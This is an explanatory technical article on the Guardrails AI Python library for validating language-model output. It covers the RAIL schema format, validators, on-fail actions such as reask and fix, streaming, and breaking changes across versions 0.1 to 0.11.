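# The Guardrails AI Python library: RAIL, validators and reasking

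## What does Guardrails do, and how does RAIL describe the output a developer wants?

Guardrails is an open-source Python library that checks the output of a large language model and acts when the output fails a check. Shreya Rajpal, a machine learning engineer who had worked at Apple and the start-up Predibase, began it in early 2023. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists the code repository's creation date as 29 January 2023 and its licence as Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code. The company that formed around the library is called Guardrails AI.

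Guardrails deals with the mismatch between the free text a language model returns and the structured data a program usually needs. The program needs fields with known names and types, most often as JSON, a plain-text format that pairs names with values and that almost any programming language can read. A model of early 2023 might return exactly that, but it might also leave out a bracket, put a polite sentence before the JSON, or return valid JSON with a wrong value, such as an incorrect interest rate.

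Rajpal ran into this in late 2022 while building tools for chatting with documents. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Keeping the AI Revolution on the Rails with Shreya Rajpal*, a 2023 podcast interview, she explained that developers who haven't trained the model can't fix it with more data. They can only change the prompt, which people mostly did by adding more instructions and exclamation marks. Her favourite prototype was meant to extract the key terms of her own Chase credit card agreement as JSON. She knew beforehand what a good answer looked like: an interest rate is a number within a reasonable range, and the name of a fee is short. She had also spent some years in self-driving, where a neural network perceives the road and feeds a rule-based system that makes decisions. The interface between the two has to keep working when the network makes a mistake, and Guardrails puts a similar interface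 around a language model.

The Guardrails AI README from the alpha period describes three steps. First, the developer writes a specification. Its core is a schema, a formal description of the fields an output must contain and the type of each. Second, the developer creates a guard from the specification. The guard is an object that holds the schema and the validators, which are pieces of code that each check one value and return a pass or a failure. Third, the developer wraps the model call with the guard by passing the function that calls the model (OpenAI's completion function, in the README) as the guard's first argument. The guard returns both the raw text and the checked result. By May 2023, any function that took a string and returned a string would work in place of OpenAI's, as Rajpal told the hosts of Latent Space's *Guaranteed quality and structure in LLM outputs*.

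### The output element

Developers originally wrote the specification in RAIL (Reliable AI Markup Language), a dialect of XML, which is a text format that labels data with nested tags, much as HTML does for web pages. A RAIL file's `<output>` element specifies the structure of the output, the type of each field, the criteria each value must meet and the corrective action for a value that fails them. The `<prompt>` element holds the text for the model. The Latent Space show notes list a third part, a script for custom validation and correction rules, but the company's later reference does not include it among the main components.

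The Guardrails AI reference *Use Guardrails via RAIL* opens with an example that closely resembles Rajpal's credit card prototype. The developer has a document from a bank and wants a list of its fees and a line about interest rates.

| Field | Element | Criteria | Action on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| `fees` | list of objects | none | none |
| `index` | integer | `1-indexed` | none given |
| `name` | string | `lower-case` and `two-words` | `noop` for case, `reask` for length |
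| `explanation` | string | `one-line` | `noop` |
| `value` | float | `percentage` | none given |
| `interest_rates` | string | `one-line` | `noop` |

With `reask` the guard calls the model again, and with `noop` it only logs the failure. So a fee name of three words can set off a second call, while a fee name in capitals goes through with a note in the log. Cut down to two of its fields, the fees part looks like this in RAIL:

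```xml
<list name="fees">
  <object>
    <string name="name" format="two-words" on-fail-two-words="reask"/>
    <float name="value" format="percentage"/>
  </object>
</list>
```

An element's tag gives its type. Scalar types, such as `string`, `integer`, `float`, `bool`, `url` and `email`, hold a single value and can't have child elements. The only non-scalar types are `list` and `object`. Each child of an object becomes a key in the JSON, and that child may itself be a list or another object, to any depth. A list can have at most one child, which describes every item, so a list can hold strings or integers but not a mixture. That child needs no name, because items in a JSON list don't have names.

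A developer can also leave a list or an object empty, in which case the model generates the contents from the element's name, description and criteria. Guardrails AI's notebook *Using Guardrails with Chat Models* runs the same example on a Chase agreement, and its XML version defines `interest_rates` as an object with no children, so the model has to choose which rates get a key. For plain text instead of JSON, the developer sets `type="string"` on the output element itself.

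A field's attributes specify everything else about it. `name` becomes the JSON key. `description` is where the developer explains to the model what belongs in the field, in this example with the question "What fees and charges are associated with my account?" Rajpal called such descriptions a kind of proxy prompt and found that they improved the output. `format` lists the criteria, separated by semicolons, and a criterion can take parameters after a colon, as in `min-val: 0` for a minimum of zero. Each criterion corresponds to a validator class in Python; `two-words`, for instance, selects a class named `TwoWords`. Each criterion works only on certain types, so `two-words` applies to strings and `positive` to integers and floats.

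Later documentation mostly uses `validators` where the early files had `format`, and puts the publisher's name before each criterion. On Guardrails AI's *Output Element* reference page, the lower limit of zero becomes `guardrails/valid_range:0`. The two spellings still appear together, sometimes within one example.

The remaining attribute specifies the action to take when a criterion fails. Its name is `on-fail-` followed by the criterion's name, so the fee name in the bank example can have two such attributes with different values. This lets a developer decide how much a failure matters for each criterion.

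### From specification to prompt

The `<prompt>` element in the bank example begins with an instruction to answer the questions from the document and enter "None" where the document has no answer. Placeholders follow, each written with a dollar sign and curly brackets.

`${document}` is a variable whose value the developer supplies when calling the model, and `${output_schema}` marks where the schema goes. The other two placeholders, `${gr.xml_prefix_prompt}` and `${gr.json_suffix_prompt}`, stand for prompt fragments that come with the library. The prefix introduces the XML below it as a description of the information to extract. The suffix instructs the model to return only a valid JSON object that follows the types and formats in the XML, with `null` wherever it is unsure. The model therefore gets two instructions for missing information, "None" from the developer and `null` from the library.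 Some versions of the suffix add short examples that pair XML with JSON, such as a two-word lower-case string field with the value "example one". Guardrails inserts the schema when the guard is created and the document only when the model is called, as *Accurate AI Information Retrieval with Guardrails* (Mohiuddin, 2024) shows by printing the partly filled prompt.

Chat models take a series of messages with roles instead of one block of text. To support them, RAIL first added an `<instructions>` element for the system message, and later a `<messages>` element that covers the system, user and assistant roles and replaces the two earlier elements. Release notes in Safety's *Guardrails-ai*, an entry in a database of Python packages, list that replacement under version 0.5.3. Guardrails AI's 2026 documentation still uses the ready-made fragments.

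What the model receives in place of `${output_schema}` is a compiled copy of the output element. "Compiled" is a large word for the operation, which the company also calls "passthrough": Guardrails copies the XML, deletes the on-fail attributes and pastes the rest into the prompt. The fee name from the bank example would arrive as

```xml
<string name="name" format="two-words"/>
```

with the `reask` instruction gone. The model needs to know that the name should have two words. It has no use for the program's plans in case the name has three. The first releases did not make this cut. On the package page for release 0.1.0rc3, Guardrails AI prints a compiled prompt about bank runs that still contains `on-fail-length="reask"`.

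The criteria themselves normally seem to reach the model, though the documentation is unclear. In its reference, the company mentions removing only on-fail attributes. But the field in the before-and-after illustration has no on-fail attributes, and it still loses its `validators` attribute, leaving only the name and description. A model given that prompt would learn of the two-word rule only by breaking it. The Chase notebook, however, contains the full prompt from an actual run, where the fee name still has `guardrails/lowercase; guardrails/two_words` in its `format` attribute. The schema for that run came from a Python class, but Guardrails AI states that both ways of defining a schema lead to the same prompt. The notebook is better evidence than the illustration because it shows a prompt that was actually used.

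The main idea of RAIL is to use one rule as both an instruction and a check. The developer writes `two-words` once, and Guardrails includes it in the prompt and uses it to select the validator that checks the answer. Someone who keeps the instructions in a prompt and the checks in a separate script has to change both whenever a rule changes, and is likely to forget one eventually. Because the schema reaches the model only as text in a prompt, RAIL can make a bad answer less likely and catch it afterward, but can't prevent it.

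How much Guardrails catches depends on what the developer specified. In the notebook's run, on the first 6,000 characters of the Chase agreement, the guard returned seven fees and five interest rates, all with the right fields and types. The late payment fee is 40.0, in dollars, while the foreign transaction fee is 3.0, a percentage. The cash advance fee is 10.0, but the agreement has "$10 or 5%", whichever is greater. The My Chase Plan fee is 0.0, its introductory rate, although the agreement charges 1.72% a month afterwards. The field's description allowed a dollar amount or a percentage, so all of these values are valid floats and break no rule. The explanation for the annual membership fee is "None". This could mean that the bank charges nothing, since the agreement also has "None" at that point, or that the model followed the instruction for missing answers, and a program reading the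 JSON could not distinguish the two.

### When RAIL doesn't recognise something

By default, Guardrails raises no error when a developer asks for a type or criterion it doesn't have. It treats an unknown type as a string, runs no quality checks on the field, and leaves the unknown tag or attribute in the schema sent to the model. Guardrails AI says this is useful because models often produce a sensible string for a type the library doesn't support. Setting `strict="true"` on the output element makes Guardrails raise an error instead.

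The bank example relies on the lenient default. According to the notebook, a few of its formatters have no support, and Guardrails will pass them to the model without enforcing them. The notebook doesn't name them, but they are most likely `1-indexed` and `percentage`, because it installs validators only for lower case, two words and one line. If so, Guardrails asks the model for a percentage in the `value` field but doesn't enforce it, even though the rule looks just like the two-word rule on `name`.

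Mistakes get through in the same way. In the notebook's XML, the fee name has an on-fail attribute for `lower-case`, but its list of criteria contains `one_line` and `two_words` and no check on case. The notebook still builds a guard from the file. A misspelt criterion would presumably get through too. `strict` looks like the safer setting for anyone who relies on the checks, and it is odd that the developer has to turn it on.

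### Why XML

Rajpal told Latent Space that the question people asked her most was "why XML". Her first version used Python classes, which she found too verbose because she knew what the finished dictionary should look like and didn't want to write classes to get it. She then tried several notations, including TypeScript, but kept having to put information about a field into the name of its key. XML offered a cleaner separation, with a field's properties (its description, its criteria, what to do on failure) in attributes and its nested fields in child elements.

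The interviewer had asked about YAML and JSON. Rajpal didn't address either by name, but the argument applies to both. JSON has no attributes, so a description and a nested field would both be keys in the same object, and distinguishing them would require another convention. JSON Schema, the usual way to describe JSON in JSON, uses reserved words for this, which adds extra layers. Rajpal also said she had looked briefly at SQL, the database query language, and thought a new dialect of it would be harder to learn than a few tags.

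Much of the rest of RAIL's design came from web pages. The `format` attribute works like a `style` attribute in HTML, and the on-fail attributes work like JavaScript event handlers, which run code when something happens on the page. Rajpal named this combination of event handlers and declarative markup as one of her two biggest inspirations, along with Pydantic, a Python library for validating data. She also wanted people who don't write code to be able to use the format. She tried it on friends who weren't engineers and said they picked it up. In the library's first week, a product manager asked her for a visual interface for colleagues who couldn't program, and RAIL's tree of tags would have suited such an interface well.

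The company's reference also describes RAIL as language agnostic, meaning that software in any programming language can enforce a specification. This is true of the file format, since practically every language has an XML parser, but to enforce specifications in a new language, someone has to rewrite the `TwoWords` check and every other validator. Guardrails AI's February 2025 README listed Python and JavaScript as supported and other languages as work in progress, and did not mention RAIL.

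RAIL's HTML-like syntax also had drawbacks. An ampersand has a special meaning in XML, so a developer who types a bare `&` in a prompt gets a syntax error and has to write `&amp;` instead. This happened often enough for Guardrails AI to include it in its *Frequently asked questions*. The library's parsing of RAIL files also had a security flaw.

Several of RAIL's promised advantages were still missing when the later reference was written. The alpha README's roadmap included a compiler from RAIL to TypeScript, an extension for the VS Code editor and a next version of the RAIL format. The TypeScript compiler mattered most, because nobody knew whether raw XML was the best way to explain a schema to a model, and the README raised the possibility of more compilers to find out. The later reference still lists TypeScript compilation as "coming soon", and XML passthrough is the only option. Code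 completion for RAIL files is also still planned, as is the `required` attribute, which is meant to make the guard keep asking until a field is right. That attribute already appears in the company's examples and in the prompts that the library sends.

Rajpal had told Latent Space that a code-first version was coming for people who really hate XML. That version came in September 2023, when Guardrails AI (2023) announced that version 0.2.0 could build a guard from a Pydantic model, a Python class with typed fields that is close to the classes she had first set aside. Guardrails AI's 2026 reference page, *Guards*, still lists two ways to create a guard from RAIL, and the examples in the RAIL reference, including those with the newer `<messages>` element, still begin with `version="0.1"`.

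## What happens when a model's output fails a check?

A guard runs a loop in which it calls the model, parses the text, validates the result and, if something failed, asks the model again. Guardrails AI runs the checks that need the least compute first, and a failure there ends the round before the heavier checks start. Some validators run large models of their own, so this order avoids wasting compute on text that isn't JSON.

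Suppose that, with the bank-fees specification, the model reads the Chase agreement and names the first fee "annual membership fee", which is three words where the rule allows two.

### From text to fields

The guard sends the completed prompt to the model. A developer who already has the model's text can pass it to `guard.parse` instead, and the guard skips the call. If the call fails, the loop ends with an exception. According to Guardrails AI's description of the loop, automatic retries after timeouts and rate limits ended with version 0.5.0. The company's *Error and Remediation* still describes these retries, with pauses of up to sixty seconds, but the error names it lists belong to an old version of OpenAI's client. Developers on a recent version should probably handle dropped connections themselves.

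The guard fixes many problems during parsing, before any check runs. It first looks for JSON inside the response, so an introductory sentence before the JSON causes no problem. It then removes fields that aren't in the schema, unless the schema allows extra ones. Finally, it converts types where it can, so the string `"1"` becomes the number 1.

Next, the guard compares the result with the schema. If a field is missing, or a value still has the wrong type after conversion, the round ends before any validator runs. If the structure is right, the validators run from the inside out, starting with the name, explanation and value of each fee, then the fee itself, then the list. The developers assumed that a container was unlikely to pass if its contents had failed. Guardrails AI has since questioned this assumption, because a typical check on a list counts the items regardless of their contents.

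### What a validator receives and returns

A validator's `validate` method receives the value and a dictionary of metadata, which the developer supplies with the call to provide anything else the check needs. It returns a `PassResult`, or a `FailResult` with an error message and sometimes a corrected value, `fix_value`. In version 0.1, the method also received the field's key and the whole schema, and had to return the schema. Developers can now write a check on a fee's name without handling the rest of the output.

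The worked example in Guardrails AI's *Migrating to 0.2.0* is `ValidLength`, which checks the length of a string or list against a minimum and a maximum. Slightly shortened, the part for values that are too long looks like this:

```python
if self._max is not None and len(value) > self._max:
    return FailResult(
        error_message=f"Value has length greater than {self._max}. ...",
        fix_value=value[: self._max],
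    )
```

If the maximum length is ten, a twelve-character name fails, and the corrected value is its first ten characters. The class's description says that values that are too short are padded with empty elements, but the code repeats the last element instead. With a minimum of five, "fee" becomes "feeee", which satisfies the rule. An empty string has no last character to repeat, so the code would crash with an index error instead of returning a failure.

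The error message also has a flaw. When the developer sets only a minimum, the message still includes the maximum and ends with a request for an output "shorter than None characters". This would matter little to a person reading a log, but the guard also puts the message into its next prompt to the model.

### Eight actions for one bad name

When the two-words validator checks "annual membership fee", it returns a failure with a corrected value of "annual membership", the first two words. Guardrails AI's *Validator OnFail Actions* defines eight on-fail actions that the guard can take.

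| Action | What the guard does | Result for "annual membership fee" |
|---|---|---|
| `noop` | logs the failure and changes nothing | the name stays as it is |
| `exception` | raises an error | the program gets the error and no output |
| `fix` | substitutes the corrected value | "annual membership" |
| `filter` | drops the failing field | the fee has an explanation and a value but no name |
| `refrain` | withholds the whole output | the program gets no fees at all |
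| `reask` | calls the model again | a new name, which the guard checks in turn |
| `fix_reask` | applies the fix, checks again, and reasks only if that fails | "annual membership", with no second call |
| `custom` | runs a function the developer wrote | whatever the function returns |

The default action is `noop`, according to Guardrails AI's *Use on_fail actions*. For complex applications, the company recommends `exception` over fixes and reasks because the program can then catch the error and respond according to which validator failed.

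`filter` and `refrain` can both leave a program with less data than a developer might expect. The guard checks the structure before it runs the validators, so a filtered fee can reach the program without a name even though the schema requires one. With `refrain`, one three-word name makes the program lose every fee and all the interest rates. The action table lists `None` as the replacement, but Guardrails AI describes the function that applies `refrain` as returning an empty value of the appropriate type, so a program that tests only for `None` might not detect that the output was withheld.

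`fix_reask` checks the value again after fixing it, because a fix can fail. If a rule requires two words and the model names a fee "overdraft", keeping the first two words still leaves only one, so the guard has to call the model again. A fix can also satisfy the rule but spoil the value. Cutting "my chase plan" to two words leaves "my chase", which no longer names the plan. The guard in the Chase notebook returned that same name even though its two-words check used the `reask` action, so a second call doesn't protect against a rule that doesn't suit the data.

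When a fix works, it avoids another model request. Rajpal's example for Latent Space was a database query with a misspelt table name. The program can correct the name locally by matching it against the tables that exist.

A custom function receives the failed value and the `FailResult`. The guard treats an ordinary return value as a fix, but the function can also return an object such as `Filter`, which makes the guard drop the field. In the conference talk *Trust, but Verify*, Rajpal (2023) also listed falling back on another system as a possible response. The eight actions don't include a fallback, so a custom function seems the natural place for one.

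When a field has several validators, the order of their actions matters. If the validators run one after another, the guard applies their actions in the order the developer listed them. If they run concurrently, an exception takes effect first, then `filter` and `refrain`, then `reask`, and `fix` last. In the notebook, the fee name has a lower-case check with `fix` and a two-words check with `reask`, and "Annual Membership Fee" would fail both. A sequential guard would convert the name to lower case and then ask for a shorter one, while a concurrent guard would reask immediately and skip the lower-case fix. Skipping it does little harm because the new name has to pass both checks.

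### Asking the model again

In the same talk, Rajpal credited a tweet by Alex Graveley, the creator of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, with a short statement of the reasking idea. A program checks the output against a constraint and, if the output violates it, puts the output and the broken rule into a new prompt and generates again. She added that the tweet was recent and that Guardrails had existed since the beginning of the year. The library therefore didn't get the method from his tweet.

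For each failed field, the guard creates a `FieldReAsk` object and puts it in the output where the bad value was. Guardrails AI's *Logs and History* includes one from a game in which the player meets opponents in an enchanted forest. The model had chosen to fight with a spoon, and the error message listed the permitted weapons: crossbow, axe, sword and fork. In the same format, the object for the bank example would look roughly like this:

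```json
{
  "incorrect_value": "annual membership fee",
  "fail_results": [
    {"outcome": "fail", "error_message": "...", "fix_value": "annual membership"}
  ],
  "path": ["fees", 0, "name"]
}
```

The guard builds the second prompt from these objects. The prompt contains the failed value and the validator's error message, and can repeat the source material. In Rajpal's example, a help-centre chatbot invents the location of a password setting. The reask prompt identifies the invented part and includes the help articles again, with an instruction to correct the error. Developers can replace the standard wording with their own `reask_messages`.

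The suggested correction seems to reach the model as well. In the run that Mohiuddin published, GPT-4 Turbo gave the second fee a three-word name. The guard marked the name as incorrect, attached a suggested correction and called the model again, and the new output conformed. In an example from the company's guide to on-fail actions, GPT-4o mini was prompted to make up a person and email address while a validator forbade personal information. After one reask, it passed the check by returning `<PERSON>` and `<EMAIL_ADDRESS>`, which were useless as a reply to the prompt but are the same placeholders that the validator's own fix inserts.

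The error message is whatever text the validator's author wrote, so it can mislead the model. Guardrails AI demonstrates the actions for a failed check with a small profanity validator and the output "damn you!". According to its explanation, the reask prompt quotes that phrase as the offending value. But in the printed code, the validator deletes the swear word before composing the message, so the model would read that "you!" contains toxic language.

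The `full_schema_reask` setting determines whether the model regenerates the whole output or only the incorrect values. According to Guardrails AI, it defaults to true for a guard built from a Pydantic model and false otherwise. So with a RAIL file, the model would supply only a new name for the first fee, while with the equivalent Pydantic class it would rewrite all the fees and interest rates. A full rewrite uses more tokens and may change values that were already right.

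After a field-level reask, the guard has to combine the new answer with the first one. According to Guardrails AI's *History and Logs*, the valid output of a single round may be a "partial structure", and the status of the whole call is based on the final merged output. The documentation doesn't explain how the merge works, but the guard presumably uses the `path` to put the new name in the first item of `fees` and leave the rest of the first answer unchanged.

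If the guard can't parse the response as JSON, it creates a `NonParseableReAsk`. If the JSON parses but doesn't match the schema, it creates a `SkeletonReAsk`. Neither has a path, because the error applies to the whole response. In a log from the forest game that fits the second case, the model first chose to freeze in front of a grizzly but left out the required duration, then gave the duration as `null`, and on the third attempt gave it as 1.

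`num_reasks` sets the maximum number of further model calls, and reasking stops earlier if the output passes. The default for a guarded call is 1, so there are at most two model calls. The limit is on rounds, not fields, so one reask prompt can include three bad fee names.

Structural errors count toward the same reask limit. Suppose the first answer leaves out a fee's `value` and also contains the name "annual membership fee". The guard stops at the missing field, so the two-words check doesn't run and the reask covers only the structure. The second answer has every field but still has the three-word name. The two-words check now runs and fails, but the default limit allows no more calls.

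### What the program gets back

The guard returns a `ValidationOutcome`, which replaced the earlier pair of raw and validated output. Its `raw_llm_output` field holds the model's text, `validated_output` holds the checked result, and `validation_passed` is true or false. It also includes any error message. If the guard has run out of reasks, `reask` holds the one it would have sent next.

If a reask is still pending when Guardrails returns its result, `validated_output` is `None`, as Guardrails AI's *Migrating to 0.3.0* explains. A fix puts a usable value in the output, but a pending reask leaves a `FieldReAsk` object where the program expects a string, so Guardrails withholds the structure and keeps the invalid output under `reask`. In the bank example, if the model returns a three-word name twice, a developer who chose `reask` gets no validated fees, while one who chose `noop` gets all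 the fees, with one name too long.

With `noop`, `validated_output` contains the failed value. In the company's demonstration, a sentence with a name and email address came back unchanged and `validation_passed` was false. A program should therefore check `validation_passed` as well as whether `validated_output` is empty.

The guard also records how it reached the result. `Guard.history` contains a `Call` for each time the program ran the guard, and each `Call` contains an `Iteration` for the first round and one for every reask. An iteration includes the raw output, the parsed output, each validator's result and any reasks that followed. Rajpal told Latent Space that she built the logs for her own debugging, since this information passes through the guard anyway.

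Guardrails provides token counts for a whole call and for each iteration, though the documentation limits them to OpenAI models. The forest example has 966 tokens for a call and 633 for a first step. The difference of 333 tokens is not a reliable measure of the tokens used by reasking, because the printed pieces come from more than one run. The player fights with a spoon in one piece and freezes in another, and the validated duration is 3 where the last raw output has 1.

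### Streaming

Models can also stream an answer, sending it piece by piece as they generate it. This suits chat applications, but the user may have read the beginning of the answer by the time a check fails. Guardrails AI lists only `noop` and `exception` as compatible with streaming, because neither needs to change text that has already been sent.

The documentation contradicts itself about using `fix` with streaming. Guardrails AI's *Handling Fix Results for Streaming in Guardrails* describes a working method. Validators need different amounts of text to run their checks, so each collects and corrects its own pieces independently. The guard waits until every validator has a result, then merges the corrections. For example, a privacy check and a lower-case check together turn "JOE is FUNNY and LIVES in NEW york" into `<PERSON> is funny and lives in <LOCATION>`. The company warns that the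 merge can go wrong where two corrections overlap. The table is probably out of date on this point, given how specific the method is, but a developer who needs streamed fixes should test them first.

The sources agree that streaming doesn't support reasks. Guardrails AI (2024) called this a drawback in January 2024 and planned to add support, but the later table still marks `reask` and `fix_reask` as unsupported.

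## How did the library move from RAIL to Pydantic, and what changed from version 0.1 to 0.11?

Pydantic first came into Guardrails through RAIL files. Guardrails AI's *Releases* first mentions it under version 0.1.4. The developer wrote a Python class in a `<script>` element inside the XML, decorated it with `register_pydantic`, and named it in a `<pydantic>` tag in the output element. This put Python code into a format meant for any language, where most code editors would treat the code as plain text.

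With version 0.2.0, on 7 September 2023, Guardrails AI removed the script element and the decorator and let developers build a guard directly from a class in their own program. Guardrails AI's migration guide converts an example in which the model invents people, each with a name, an age and a Californian zip code. Simplified, with shorter names and without the two checks on the zip code, the new form looks like this:

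```python
@register_validator(name="plausible-age", data_type="integer")
class PlausibleAge(Validator):
    def validate(self, value, metadata):
        if value < 0 or value > 150:
            return FailResult(error_message="Give an age from 0 to 150.")
        return PassResult()

class Person(BaseModel):
    name: str
    zip_code: str
    age: int = Field(..., validators=[PlausibleAge(on_fail="reask")])

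class People(BaseModel):
    people: List[Person]

guard = Guard.from_pydantic(People, prompt=prompt)
```

The guide's 0.1 version has the age comparison backwards, as `0 >= v >= 150`. No number is both at most 0 and at least 150, so the old check would reject every age. The conversion fixes the comparison, but the new classes and prompt don't include the number of people, which the RAIL file specified as three.

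In the old file, a single attribute, `on-fail-pydantic="reask"`, set the action for every check on the person. Now each check has its own action, so a developer can reask for a bad zip code and only log an odd age. But developers had to rewrite Pydantic validator methods as registered Guardrails classes, which takes more code.

In its announcement, Guardrails AI called Pydantic a "first class citizen" and said the main benefit was being able to embed Guardrails directly in an application. The schema could now share classes with the rest of the program, and an editor could check it like any other Python code. The same release added `Guard.from_string`, which handles plain text without XML or a class.

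Moving from RAIL to Pydantic sacrificed language independence, since only Python can read a Pydantic class. This mattered little in practice, because no other language had its own copies of the validators. Even the JavaScript version runs the Python library through a bridge and needs Python 3.10 or newer on the same machine, according to Guardrails AI's *Introduction*.

RAIL remained supported through this change and each later migration. The model still received XML in the converted example, because the prompt keeps the library's XML prefix. Guardrails AI's later page on structured data offers "Pydantic or Markup (i.e. RAIL)". The company doesn't seem to have tested its examples much, since the RAIL sample in its *Migrating to 0.6.0* contains the tag `<message="system">`, which is not valid XML.

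### The breaking changes

Every minor version from 0.2 to 0.6 broke existing code. Some of the changes raise an error immediately, while others leave the program running but change its behaviour.

| Version | Date | What developers had to change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2.0 | 7 September 2023 | script elements, `register_pydantic`, prompt variables, custom validators, `choice` tags |
| 0.3.0 | 20 December 2023 | code that unpacks the result, code that reads `Guard.state` |
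| 0.4.0 | around the Hub's launch on 15 February 2024 | validator imports and some validator names; `parse` on strings (deprecated) |
| 0.5.0 | July 2024 | optional arguments passed by position, asynchronous calls, `json` prompt fragments, Python 3.8, Pydantic 1, OpenAI client 0.x |
| 0.6.0 | probably late 2024 | `prompt` and `instructions` arguments, custom model functions, reliance on `noop` as the default or on automatic schema text, constructor names |
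| 0.9.0 | before April 2026 | `use_many`, repeated calls to `use`, fetching and saving guards on a server |
| 0.11.0 | probably mid-2026 | nothing at once; Hub installs, `guardrails.hub` imports and hosted inference by a deadline |

The date for 0.6.0 is inferred from Safety's copy of the release notes, where the next release includes a batch of November documentation changes. DepScope, a database of software packages, lists four releases of 0.7 and three of 0.8, and dates 0.10.0 to 3 April 2026, after four alpha releases. It doesn't describe what changed in any of them.

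### 0.2 and 0.3: prompts and results

In version 0.1, prompts used Python's string formatting, which treats a curly bracket as the start of a variable. Developers had to double every literal bracket, and prompts that ask for JSON tend to have many. Version 0.2 switched to a template method that marks variables with a dollar sign, so `{document}` became `${document}`. The library's own prompt fragments got a `gr.` prefix, so `@json_suffix_prompt` became `${gr.json_suffix_prompt}`.

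Guardrails AI supplied search-and-replace patterns for the conversion, but their results need checking. The pattern for variables also matches `{}`, an empty dictionary in Python, and turns it into a syntax error. The pattern for fragments matches any word after an `@` at the start of a line, including Python decorators such as `@register_validator`. It also misses indented fragments, like those in the guide's Person example. If a developer forgot to convert a prompt, the library raised no error and sent `{document}` to the model as text. In version 0.2.2 the developers added a warning for prompts without variables.

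The simpler interface for validators came in the same release. So did a new shape for `choice`, the RAIL tag that makes the model pick one of several structures. If the player in a game could fight or flee, the old output had the choice at the top level and its details under a second key:

```json
{"action": "fight", "fight": {"fight_move": "punch"}}
```

The new output keeps them together in one object:

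```json
{"choice": {"action": "fight", "fight_move": "punch"}}
```

This follows a pattern from OpenAPI, a standard for describing web interfaces, and two Pydantic classes can express it directly. Any program that read the move from under `fight` had to change.

Rajpal (2023), in *Announcing Guardrails AI 0.3.0*, listed streaming, input validation and support for Anthropic and Hugging Face models among the new features. The release also broke existing code by changing what the guard returned. Before 0.3, a guarded call returned two values and `parse` returned one, but from 0.3 both returned a `ValidationOutcome`. Guardrails AI made this object iterable, so old code could unpack it by adding `*rest` to the variables on the left of the assignment. Without it, code that unpacks two values stops with an error. A line such as `validated_output = guard.parse(...)` still runs, but the variable now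 holds the whole `ValidationOutcome`.

With the redesigned history in version 0.3, developers could check whether the last step had passed by reading `guard.history.last.status`. Before that, they had to write code to go through each validator's logs and count the failures.

### 0.4: validators leave the library

Until version 0.4, the library included the validators, so a project that only checked the length of a string installed the same package as one that used a machine-learning model to detect toxic language. Guardrails AI's *Migrating to 0.4.0* says the validators were moved out to make the core package smaller and let each project install only the ones it needs.

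The validators moved to Guardrails Hub, a catalogue that Guardrails AI's *The Future of AI Reliability Is Open and Collaborative* (2024) describes as a place for developers to find, build and share validators. Installing a validator took more steps than before. The developer got an API key from the Hub's website, entered it with `guardrails configure`, ran a command such as `guardrails hub install hub://guardrails/regex_match`, and imported the validator from `guardrails.hub`.

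The same release let developers start from the validators, with no schema at all. The launch post has this example, which checks a text for the names of competitors and then for toxic language:

```python
guard = Guard().use(
    CompetitorCheck(competitors=["Apple", "Samsung"])
).use(
    ToxicLanguage()
)
```

A guard built this way treats the output as a string. RAIL and Pydantic start with fields and attach checks to them, which is an indirect way to screen a chatbot's replies. The guide deprecated `parse` for strings in favour of `validate`, a clearer name, although the launch post still uses `parse`.

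### 0.5: a server, and schemas outside the prompt

Guardrails AI's *Introducing Guardrails Server* (2024) describes the server as users' most requested feature by far. It runs the guards in a separate process, which takes work off the application's main thread, and accepts requests in the format of OpenAI's API. A program in any language with an OpenAI client can therefore use a guard by changing the address it calls. This restored some of the language independence that RAIL was meant to provide, although the specification and validators stay in Python and programs in other languages send text to them.

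Guardrails AI's *Migrating to 0.5.0* also describes the library's extended use of function calling, a feature of model APIs that lets a model request the use of outside tools. The developer sends a list of functions, each with a JSON Schema for its arguments, and the model replies with a function's name and a set of arguments. Guardrails describes a function whose arguments are the fields of the output schema, then takes the model's arguments as the output without needing to run the function.

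Guardrails had already done this automatically for OpenAI's chat models when the guard was built from a Pydantic class. From version 0.5 it worked for any guard, including one built from a RAIL file. Developers could also generate the function themselves with `json_function_calling_tool` and decide when to send it.

Constrained decoding, also new in 0.5, gives a stronger guarantee. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. According to Guardrails AI, a program that tracks its position in the JSON can determine which tokens are valid there and set the probability of all the others to zero. If the schema defines a dog's weight as a decimal number, the model can't output "heavy". Guardrails AI compares this process to filling in the blanks of a ready-made JSON text.

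Constrained decoding needs access to the model's probabilities, so the library offers it only for Hugging Face models, through a package called jsonformer. The examples use TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters that might otherwise struggle to produce valid JSON. Constrained decoding guarantees only the form of the output. In one example, a receipt lists two pairs of boots and "$100", and the total of $300 is correct only if $100 covers both pairs. The decoder ensures that `price` is a number, but the schema doesn't specify whether it should be the price of one pair (50) or of the whole line (100).

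Model providers were meanwhile adding similar features to their own services. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, JSON mode, released in 2023, makes models more reliable at producing valid JSON but doesn't guarantee a particular schema. OpenAI designed Structured Outputs to match the developer's schema exactly. It released the feature in August 2024, just as Guardrails AI was about to publish *Construction Derby* (2024), a comparison of ways to get JSON from a model. The article opens with a note that it predates OpenAI's feature and remains relevant for open-source models.

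These features do much of what RAIL's prompt text did. When Rajpal began the library in early 2023, developers using OpenAI's models had to put any schema in the prompt, and the model might not follow it. With function calling or Structured Outputs, developers send the schema in a separate part of the request, and with Structured Outputs the provider also enforces it. Repeating the schema in the prompt uses extra tokens and adds little. Models without such features still need the schema in the prompt, and a provider's schema doesn't replace checks on meaning, such as whether a reply mentions a competitor.

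### 0.6: fewer surprises

Up to version 0.5, Guardrails sometimes added formatting hints to a prompt when it detected XML or a structured schema. Guardrails AI stopped this in 0.6 because the unrequested changes confused developers. It also stopped selecting a function automatically for OpenAI models. A developer who wants schema text now has to put a placeholder such as `${gr.complete_xml_suffix_v2}` in the prompt.

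The company's introductory page still describes the choice between function calling and schema text as happening "under the hood". But in the README example for version 0.9.1, the developer adds the placeholder by hand, as the migration guide requires.

A single list of messages replaced the separate arguments for prompts and instructions. The default on-fail action changed from `noop` to `exception`, because under `noop` new users couldn't tell whether their validators were working.

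The delivery example from the 0.5 guide would behave differently under the new default. Its validator requires a customer's name to be exactly two capitalised words and sets no action. Two of the three customers are "Nelson and Murdock" and "Polk and Wardell". If the model copies those names, version 0.5 logs two failures and returns the schedule, while 0.6 raises an error and returns no schedule. The company's guide to on-fail actions still gives `noop` as the default, so setting the action explicitly is safest.

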